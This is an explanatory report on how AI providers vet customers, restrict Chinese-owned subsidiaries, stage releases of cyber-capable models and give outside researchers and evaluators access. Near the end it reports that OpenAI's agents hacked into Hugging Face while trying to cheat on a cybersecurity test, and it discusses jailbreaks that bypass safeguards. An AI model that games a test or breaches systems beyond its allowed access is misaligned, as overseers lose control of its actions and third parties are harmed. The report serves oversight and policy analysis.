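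Negotiation does not necessarily mean weaker oversight, because a provider probably knows more about a company it has a contract with, and whose engineers it talks to, than about someone who has bought $500 of credit with a card. But a regulator would need the provider's records to check how closely a customer is overseen. Even the tier name can mislead, because Anthropic's console shows "Custom" for every organization that uses Claude Platform on AWS, whatever its actual tier.

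## Checking who the customer is

A provider can use several checks to learn more about a customer than a payment record shows. The simplest takes a few seconds and proves almost nothing about the customer, while the most thorough may require tracing a company's owners through several countries. OpenAI and Anthropic now use most of these checks, but they apply the stricter ones only to some customers.

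### From an e-mail address to a passport

When a provider e-mails a code to a new customer, a correct reply shows that the customer can read messages at that address. A text message does the same for a phone number. Phone numbers cost a little more to collect in bulk than e-mail addresses. But a phone number can be all that someone needs to open an account, since OpenAI has a help entry on signing up with only a phone number. A company can also prove that it controls a web domain, which ties the account to the company's website but not to any particular person there.

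Everyone who buys API credit by card also passes a payment check. The bank that issued the card has usually identified its holder, but the provider doesn't see the bank's records.

Providers estimate location mainly from the customer's internet address. Anthropic closes its commercial services to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. But a virtual private network (VPN) makes a connection appear to come from another country. Some people in China use one to reach ChatGPT or Claude, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. Even an accurate location doesn't show who someone works for.

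A government identity document is the first check that ties an account to a named person. OpenAI introduced this check for API customers in April 2025, when a "Verified Organization" status began to unlock its advanced models (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Under its current rules (*API Organization Verification*), OpenAI may require identity verification, business verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features or models. For identity verification, a person photographs an original, unexpired document from a supported country and may also have to take a selfie.

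OpenAI's check lets each person verify only one account or organization. This limit is probably the most useful part of the check against someone who wants many accounts, because verifying ten accounts takes ten people with valid documents. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI to use the check for this purpose and to keep out developers from hostile countries. The limit is awkward for a freelancer who sets up accounts for several clients, and it doesn't stop someone from paying strangers to verify accounts.

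Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. A spokesperson told Business Today that this applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse (*Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude*, 2026). The written rules in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* are broader, as users may also have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Anthropic describes the scheme as covering "a few use cases" but doesn't list them.

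### Companies, owners and purposes

Both companies can also ask an organization to show that it legally exists. Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, plus a photo ID from the person who completes the check. OpenAI may also ask for official documents and proof that this person has authority to act for the organization, and may compare the answers with business or tax records. A shell company can pass these checks because it is legally registered, even if it has no staff and exists only to hide its owner.

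Identifying a customer's owner is harder than identifying the customer. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred organizations that are subject to control from regions where it doesn't offer its products, wherever those organizations operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) says this includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

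Indirect ownership can be counted in more than one way. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm. Multiplying the shares gives

0.6 × 0.6 = 36%,

which is below the threshold. But the Chinese company can outvote the other shareholders of the holding company, which can outvote those of the software firm, so it probably controls both. Anthropic doesn't give a formula. Since its rule is about control and majority ownership is only one example, it would presumably bar the software firm. A joint venture with exactly 50% Chinese ownership would also require a judgement about control.

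Anthropic does not ask for a list of shareholders in its verification instructions. It can look up a company by its registration number, but many public registers list only the immediate owner or no owner at all. Anthropic therefore seems to depend on other evidence to enforce the ownership rule.

OpenAI may also ask what an organization does or intends to do with its models. The answer proves very little on its own, since anyone can claim to be testing their own company's security, but the provider can later compare it with what the account does. If a firm that said it would summarise invoices starts asking how to break into power stations, the mismatch is a reason to investigate.

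### Authentication and customer due diligence

Authentication establishes that whoever is using an account is entitled to use it, usually with a password, a code sent to a phone or an API key. Someone who opened an account under a false name can still authenticate. A know-your-customer check establishes who the customer is. In banking, it is part of a longer process called customer due diligence.

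The bank identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, even through a chain of other companies. It then screens the customer and the owners against sanctions lists, which name people and organizations it may not do business with. It gives the customer a risk rating, which determines how closely it watches the account. It also reviews the customer periodically, because a company's ownership may change after it passes the first check.

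BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes how AI companies could do something similar. They would verify each customer's identity, ask for the intended use and evidence of responsible use, and decide in advance what activity would be suspicious for that kind of customer. They would then monitor inputs and outputs and report suspicious activity to law enforcement. BlueDot Impact says no such scheme exists yet.

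OpenAI and Anthropic do some of what a full customer check involves. OpenAI's review may include "compliance or risk screening", which could well cover sanctions lists, though OpenAI doesn't specify. Neither company mentions beneficial owners or a schedule for repeating the check in its verification instructions. An organization could therefore pass honestly and later change owners without the provider learning of it.

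Due diligence is also harder for inference than for renting out computers for training. Ansari points out that training customers are usually large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, while API customers send huge numbers of small requests, often written by programs.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both suppliers confirmed this, as Constantin recounted in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military, though Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

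The sales were legal. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains that the 1260H list restricts what the Defense Department may buy. Companies that do business with the US government must also comply with the list, but it doesn't generally prohibit selling to the firms on it. US export controls on AI did not cover the subsidiaries.

OpenAI said it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and monitor for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it said, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. It also argued that AI shaped by democratic values should spread more widely than AI from authoritarian governments, according to 최's *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매*. Google said it offers its services in Singapore and Hong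 Kong under terms that prohibit distillation, and admitted that geographic restrictions alone could not prevent distillation.

Anthropic defends its ownership rule by arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It also worries that subsidiaries could build applications for the Chinese military or use distillation to develop competing models. An executive put Anthropic's lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported that, as of July 2026, Anthropic still called itself the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms outside China.

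The disagreement is mainly over whether a provider can judge a customer by its conduct. OpenAI relies on monitoring, and in June it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. That suggests monitoring can work, but OpenAI couldn't recover any outputs those users had already collected. Monitoring also can't show what a parent company does with an innocent-looking answer. Anthropic's rule avoids both problems, but it also turns away subsidiaries that would have used Claude for customer service or accounting. The rule is also hard to enforce, and the *Financial Times* found Chinese companies that still accessed Claude indirectly.

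Better identity checks would probably not have changed what happened in Singapore. OpenAI and Google could confirm whom they were serving, and OpenAI defended serving some Chinese-owned firms as a deliberate policy. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, wants to bar companies headquartered in China from using the most advanced models anywhere in the world. To enforce that, a provider would have to trace owners who may be trying to hide. The Atlantic Council draws a comparison with spyware vendors, which set up subsidiaries in new countries whenever one country tightens its rules. It recommends having resellers and business customers disclose their beneficial owners, and tracking the executives and owners of restricted firms when they reappear at new ones.

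The US government has since regulated rented computing power according to where the customer is headquartered. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that remotely provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the rule concerns access to advanced chips. This is different from buying answers from a finished model.

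### What stronger checks cost

Identity checks make a provider's logs more sensitive. Some people use chatbots as therapists or close friends, and BlueDot Impact warns that linking those conversations to a verified identity could cause harm. A journalist or a dissident might have more specific reasons to stay anonymous. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on it. It will still hand over the data if it receives a valid legal demand.

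The identity documents are also worth stealing. Anthropic keeps the ID images and selfies off its own systems by leaving them with Persona, an outside verification company, and views them there when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Its July 2026 privacy policy also allows for a template of the user's facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). If that template leaks, users can't change their face as they would a password. Users on OpenAI's developer forum have named Persona as OpenAI's verifier too, so one breach could affect customers of both companies.

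Some people can't pass identity verification. OpenAI does not accept expired, digital or temporary paper IDs, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions. A refugee whose passport has expired could fail for reasons unrelated to risk. Nationality can also matter. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether a Russian passport made someone ineligible even if they lived elsewhere.

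Others fail even though they have valid documents. A developer posting as ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID, and then found that the organization could not try again. In the thread *Organization could not be verified*, another developer reported trying a passport, a driving licence and a national ID without success, and complained of paying $200 and getting no support. These posts don't show how often honest customers fail, but OpenAI's rules make mistakes hard to correct, since nobody can manually override a result and OpenAI won't give details of a decision. Anthropic allows several attempts and then lets users contact its staff. Small developers probably suffer most, because a large company can assign someone to collect the paperwork and pursue an appeal.

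Providers also risk losing customers to rivals with looser checks. After Anthropic introduced its check, some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026) noted that ChatGPT and Gemini had no similar requirement for standard use. A provider acting alone therefore has a reason to keep its checks narrow, even if it thinks broader ones would be safer.

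### Checking fewer people more carefully

The best reply to these objections is to reserve strict checks for customers who want dangerous capabilities or very large volumes. Suppose a provider has a million honest customers, and 2% of them would fail an identity check. Checking everyone would shut out 20,000 people and leave the provider holding a million identity records. If only 1% of customers want a capability that justifies the check, checking only them reduces those numbers to 200 and 10,000.

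BlueDot Impact proposes due diligence for users of models with harmful capabilities, such as skill in synthetic biology or cyberattacks. A provider could then let a real security firm use a model to find security flaws in a bank's software, but refuse an unknown group in North Korea. The provider could drop the checks once society has adapted to the capability. OpenAI already lets customers who fail a check keep their existing access, which limits the damage. But this protects small developers only if the check covers a few unusual capabilities. If OpenAI required it for every new model, a developer who failed would fall further behind with each release.

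A volume threshold is easier to apply, because the provider already counts usage, but it is easier to avoid. If a provider verified every customer who spent more than $1,000 in a month, someone could still buy $20,000 worth of answers that month by splitting the purchases among 20 unverified accounts. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, about 25,000 fraudulent accounts made nearly 29 million exchanges, or fewer than 1,200 each on average. A threshold low enough to cover accounts like these would also cover many ordinary customers.

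## Releasing models in stages and to selected users

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million. The company worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it looked for signs of misuse and had outside researchers study the model.

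Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release, later described staged release as one of six options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Ordered from most closed to most open, they are fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Outsiders can study a more open system more easily, but its developer has less control over how people use it. OpenAI couldn't take back GPT-2's weights once people had downloaded them, whereas a provider that stages access through an API can still reverse a step.

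A staged release is meant to give the developer time to see how people misuse a model and to repair its safeguards, and to give defenders time to prepare. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Four Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, calls the defenders' time an "adaptation window", in which they can secure their systems before attackers exploit the new capabilities. The two aims call for different first users, because trusted security teams can find many flaws in software but are unlikely to commit the crimes that the developer wants to learn about.

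### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic at first limited access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for security flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain such software also got access. The announcement included instructions for open-source maintainers to apply, but none for companies.

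Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos Preview because the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outside evidence supports at least part of this. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI capabilities, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploit development, the work of turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic said that before it could release models of this class widely, it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

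On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. They included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, without those limits, went to organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic admitted that Fable's safeguards would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

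The general release came nine weeks after the restricted one. Anthropic had made the general release depend on better safeguards, not on a date or on how the first users behaved, but had not said how good the safeguards would have to be. US export controls soon interrupted access to both models, and Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations with the government's approval.

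Anthropic has kept the arrangement for later versions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small for ordinary scientific work, but it is little guide to how much the safeguards would hinder a biologist or a security tester whose whole job falls in the restricted areas.

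### How Anthropic vets security users

Since October 6, 2026, security workers have been able to apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which also loosens the safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models. The programme has three tiers. Biologists have a separate programme.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Most approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
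| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on systems to test them, and writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them | 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Higher tiers require evidence of competence and authority. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must document the company's security programme and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify if it has been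 registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work for a client.

Most of these conditions would be harder for a shell company to fake than a registration number, but organizations attest to their own background checks and account security. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses in every tier.

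In six months, access to Mythos-class models expanded from a group Anthropic had picked to any individual with a paid plan who can pass the Defense Access checks. Safeguards still vary by tier, so these individuals do not get everything a power company's testers might.

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI started its trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added further tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). It also gave the model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

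The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorized attacks. In test results from August 2026, the specialized model GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as chaining several exploits together, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% and the version for Blue users to 2%, so nearly all of the withheld offensive capability was still unavailable to Blue users. This doesn't show that Blue fails its users, because it is meant for different work, such as analysing malware and checking patches.

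Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. On September 1, OpenAI said that a small group of "alpha testers" had full access to these capabilities. The group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies (Fortune (2026)).

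OpenAI began releasing the general version two days later. Organizations in Daybreak got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) said the purpose was to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days is very little time to find a flaw, write a patch and get customers to install it. Many subscribers were unhappy even with this delay, and within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "messy rollout", TechRadar reported.

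The restriction on Astra's cyber features has lasted longer. Under OpenAI's current rules, ordinary customers and Blue users get Astra with its standard safeguards, and only Red users get it with fewer refusals. Red is open to businesses but not to individual applicants. GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialized model, requires additional approval. An individual who wants Blue must be an adult, verify their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

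OpenAI says that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, though individuals do need an eligible paid plan. Reaching a higher usage tier does not unlock every model either, and a customer may not be allowed to use a model that appears in their table of rate limits. Anthropic's programme also separates access to a model from the volume of use, because its limits of 75 and 25 count people. Twenty-five approved testers running automated agents could still use a very large number of tokens, so the ordinary rate limits and spend caps would have to restrict their usage.

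### Google's terms for designated models

Google launched its own programme, Fairwind, on September 2, 2026, with more than 650 partners. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms get priority access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing flaws. Participants must restrict it to their security staff and use protections such as multi-factor authentication.

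Google also attaches special contract terms to certain models, including some from other companies, since it resells Claude and GPT models through its cloud. It designates all versions of Mythos and Fable, as well as OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, as "Advanced AI". Customers normally have to accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* before using these models. The addendum lets Google store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days and review them with automated tools or, where necessary, authorized staff. Resellers must impose equivalent duties on many of their own customers, in a form that Google can enforce directly.

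For recent Opus and Sonnet models, the addendum applies only when a customer turns on the looser safeguards of Anthropic's verification programme. The same model can therefore come with ordinary terms for one project and stricter terms for another. This seems sensible, since the risk depends on which requests the model fulfils as well as on its capabilities.

Google applies looser rules to its own most permissive model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), which is so far the only model in a separate class called "Google Frontier Models". Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days and analyse them automatically, but the logs stay inside the customer's environment, and the terms for this class give Google's staff no right to read them. Other terms allow human review of flagged prompts for customers who signed up under Google's standard online terms, but by default exempt those with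 a negotiated master agreement. Large companies have good reasons to want confidentiality, but a customer's type of contract is a poor guide to risk, and this exemption probably reduces human oversight of some of the customers who can do the most with the model.

### What providers learn from the early period

The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model produced evidence that OpenAI used in deciding whether to release it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version that was already public. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own replica of the full model, so waiting longer would have achieved little.

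A lack of misuse among a few selected users is weak evidence, however. Suppose that one ordinary user in 10,000 would cause an incident that the provider could detect. If 200 such users try the model, the chance of seeing no incident at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

At a rate of one incident per 10,000 users, a million users would produce about 100 incidents. Project Glasswing had roughly 200 participants after its June expansion, and Anthropic had chosen them partly because it trusted them, so their rate of misuse was presumably far lower than the public's. A trial of this kind would almost certainly pass without incident, so a provider shouldn't treat that result as a reason to widen access.

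Early users can help a provider find false alarms, which are legitimate requests that its safeguards block. Security teams send requests that are hard to classify, because defenders and attackers may ask the same question about a vulnerability. OpenAI asks approved customers to report defensive requests that are blocked by mistake, and Anthropic says it is still reducing such errors. Their reports can justify looser safeguards for users who have passed the provider's checks. Finding out how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get round them requires deliberate testing.

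OpenAI told Fortune that it would widen access to Astra's cyber features through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". Outsiders can't check that condition because it includes no error rate or deadline. Access can also narrow from one version to the next. Blue users get fewer refusals than other users from GPT-6 Sol, but not from GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI gives no reason in its list of models, but the likely reason is that the later models are more capable.

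Serving one model with different safeguards also creates a weakness that GPT-2's staged release did not have. In spring 2019, nobody could prompt the full GPT-2 to misbehave, because OpenAI had not released it. Anyone who bypasses Fable's safeguards gets much of what Anthropic withholds from people who can't qualify for Mythos. Vetting determines who may have the safeguards loosened, but it doesn't make them harder to bypass. Generally available models are also catching up with restricted ones. On Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 by 67.6% to 61.7% on one benchmark and 81.3% to 78.3% on another. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to the general public, so it relies on the safeguards to keep those abilities from most of its customers.

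### Who chooses the first users

The companies mostly decide who gets access. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, organizations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios, which described Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. The companies also have a financial interest in these decisions. OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, Fortune reported, so it may most want to sell to the same customers it most wants to protect.

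Anthropic publishes a list of the evidence it looks for, so a testing firm that is refused Red Team Access can check its application against the list and try again after seven days. OpenAI's test of whether an applicant can strengthen the "ecosystem" is harder to satisfy or dispute, and it seems to favour large firms, whose work reaches more people. Neither company states in its programme rules how many applicants it accepts or how the rejected ones differ from the rest. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the criteria or personal contacts decide most cases.

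Early selection can also have lasting effects. When Anthropic introduced its three tiers, it said that existing Glasswing members would move to the highest, Specialized Access. New applicants for that tier have to show that they are authorized to test systemically important infrastructure and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. The announcement mentions no such review for existing members. Many of them might well pass, but a company that Anthropic invited in April still had an easier path than one that applied in October.

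Anthropic suggested that, in the medium term, an independent body with members from government and business might be best suited to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could choose the first users without also selling to them. For now, the US government's role in reviewing Specialized Access is the main outside check on Anthropic's choices, and it covers only the smallest tier. This role also gives that government influence over which foreign companies can use the model to test their own power grids and payment systems.

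### Defenders and well-connected firms

The best published evidence for staging is the number of flaws that the first users found. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of some 200 each. When one of these partners repairs an operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. That is a good argument for starting with large technology companies, even though they already have more security staff than anyone else.

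But the 10,000 flaws found may not all have been fixed. In April, Anthropic said that the makers of the affected software had patched the three flaws it described in detail, and that it was withholding the specifics of many others until they were fixed. The count would be more useful alongside the number of patches and the time each took. It also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of the flaws the same teams would have found with ordinary models.

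Publishing a patch also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what changed, and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. This requires writing exploits for known flaws, which was Mythos Preview's clearest advance. A hospital that takes months to install updates could therefore be worse off for a while if attackers get similar tools soon after the patches come out. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis from the think tank IAPS, described Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Anthropic added healthcare and water companies eight weeks after the launch, which was late for organizations that tend to be slow to update.

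Money also affected who could benefit. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security work and let customers with Enterprise plans scan their own code with Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The credits pay for scanning, but not for the time volunteers spend reading the reports and writing fixes.

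The security vendors Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing, and OpenAI also lets them build its cyber models into products and services they sell. Customers who could never pass the vetting themselves can then benefit, but they have to buy from a favoured vendor. Rivals without access have to compete using models that refuse most advanced requests. To show that defenders in general have gained, the providers would need to publish how quickly organizations outside the programmes received fixes and whether attacks on those organizations fell.

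## Access for outside researchers

Anyone with an API account can study a model by asking it questions, and a lot of research needs nothing more. Other research requires things that providers don't ordinarily sell, such as an unreleased version of the model, its hidden reasoning or records of its training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives two reasons to let outsiders have them: developers shouldn't be left to evaluate their own models, and they may lack the staff or the incentive to do all the necessary research themselves.

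### What each form of access allows

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what access to models outside researchers need. They reviewed the kinds of access used in published safety research and interviewed researchers. They found that a lack of access often limited the work, and that the access needed varied widely between fields. They recommended "research APIs" that would give each researcher only as much access as the project required.

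Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. They argued that auditors also need the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer), as well as information about its training and the company's own tests. An auditor who asks 10,000 questions without seeing a dangerous answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability to give one or has it but doesn't show it. Fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples) can help distinguish the two.

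According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. The paper treats these tests as the minimum for an informative audit but does not specify when an auditor needs deeper access.

| Access | A question it can help answer | How researchers get it |
|---|---|---|
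| Queries, with or without free credits | How often does the model give false answers? | An ordinary account |
| Higher rate limits | Does a very rare failure ever occur? | A higher tier or a request |
| Exemption from bans | Which wordings get round the safeguards? | Case-by-case approval |
| Early versions | Does the model need stronger safeguards at launch? | A testing partnership |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little training remove the model's refusals? | For Claude, a preview on AWS |
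| Raw reasoning | Did the model plan to deceive, or make a mistake? | A negotiated agreement |
| Activations | Does the model recognise that it is in a test? | A negotiated agreement |
| A place inside the company | Did the training encourage the bad behaviour? | The company's invitation |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats access to the model as one of three things an evaluator needs, along with information about it and enough time. An evaluator with the model's weights for three days might well learn less than one with an ordinary API and good documentation for three months.

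### Applying for free credits

OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of API credit for research on responsible deployment, risks and social effects. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university or other research organization, or to a nonprofit that does research, and live in a supported country. OpenAI checks that the applicant is genuine and that the project fits its priorities. It reviews applications every three months, and the credit usually arrives four to six weeks after a review, so someone who just misses a review can wait more than four months. The credit works on any public model and expires after a year, and researchers who change university can't take it with them.

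Anthropic also gives $1,000, or more in rare cases, but only for AI safety and alignment topics it considers high priority (Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026)). It reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and doesn't list academic affiliation as a requirement. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and may reject an application for any reason. Rejected applicants can apply again, but they get no reply and so don't know what to change. The programme excludes unreleased models and fine-tuning.

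OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy first. Anthropic's programme description sets no conditions on publishing.

The grants are small for research on rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful in one answer out of 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, a researcher needs n answers, where

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.95,

which gives n ≈ 30,000. At 1,000 output tokens each, those answers would cost $600 from Claude Opus 5.5 and $1,500 from GPT-6 Astra, without counting input. The grant would therefore cover one such test on Opus and none on Astra. A study that compared ten kinds of request would cost ten times as much.

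Rate limits matter less than money for most of these projects, since 30 million output tokens would take only 75 minutes at Anthropic's lowest standard limit. Researchers still in a free tier are the exception. OpenAI tells grant holders in its free tier that they must register a payment card, on which it places a temporary $5 hold, before they can qualify for higher limits.

### Bans and safe harbours

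Research on safeguards resembles misuse because researchers try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic acts when an organization's prompts reach certain violation rates, and holders of Anthropic grants are not exempt. Someone who tests jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) all day could have a higher violation rate than a criminal who mixes a few harmful requests with ordinary ones.

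*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect researchers who test a model in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. Its most important condition was that companies should not leave the judgement of good faith to "the sole discretion" of their own staff, as Meta and Anthropic then did. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect these researchers' accounts from termination.

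Neither company's credit programme meets this standard now. OpenAI lets suspended researchers appeal, but through its own help centre and after they have lost access. Anthropic can exempt people who work closely with one of its employees, if the employee starts an internal approval process. It directs other jailbreak researchers to its bug bounty programme. An outsider who is critical of Anthropic is less likely to have a collaborator there, and may want to study something the bounty doesn't cover.

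The companies have reason to be careful, because a blanket exemption from bans would protect criminals who claimed to be researchers. But a company could ask researchers to register an account and a test plan in advance, and let an outside panel settle disputes. This would be much less risky for the company than a blanket exemption.

### Repeating a study

Other researchers can check a result only if they can test the same model under the same conditions. Account bans make this harder, because a team that repeats a jailbreak study risks losing its accounts. Low rate limits can lead researchers to use smaller samples, which makes their results more likely to be due to chance.

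Model retirement is a bigger problem because the second team can then test only the successor, and a different result might mean either that the first team was wrong or that the model has changed. Anthropic gives researchers API access to some retired models "in special cases", at standard prices and through a separate application.

Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. However, despite its early access, the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Its finding therefore applied to a version the public never used.

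### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators now get much more than early access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (their unedited reasoning). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

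A more hurried investigation followed in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit first got two days at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

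On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise and spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic first chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

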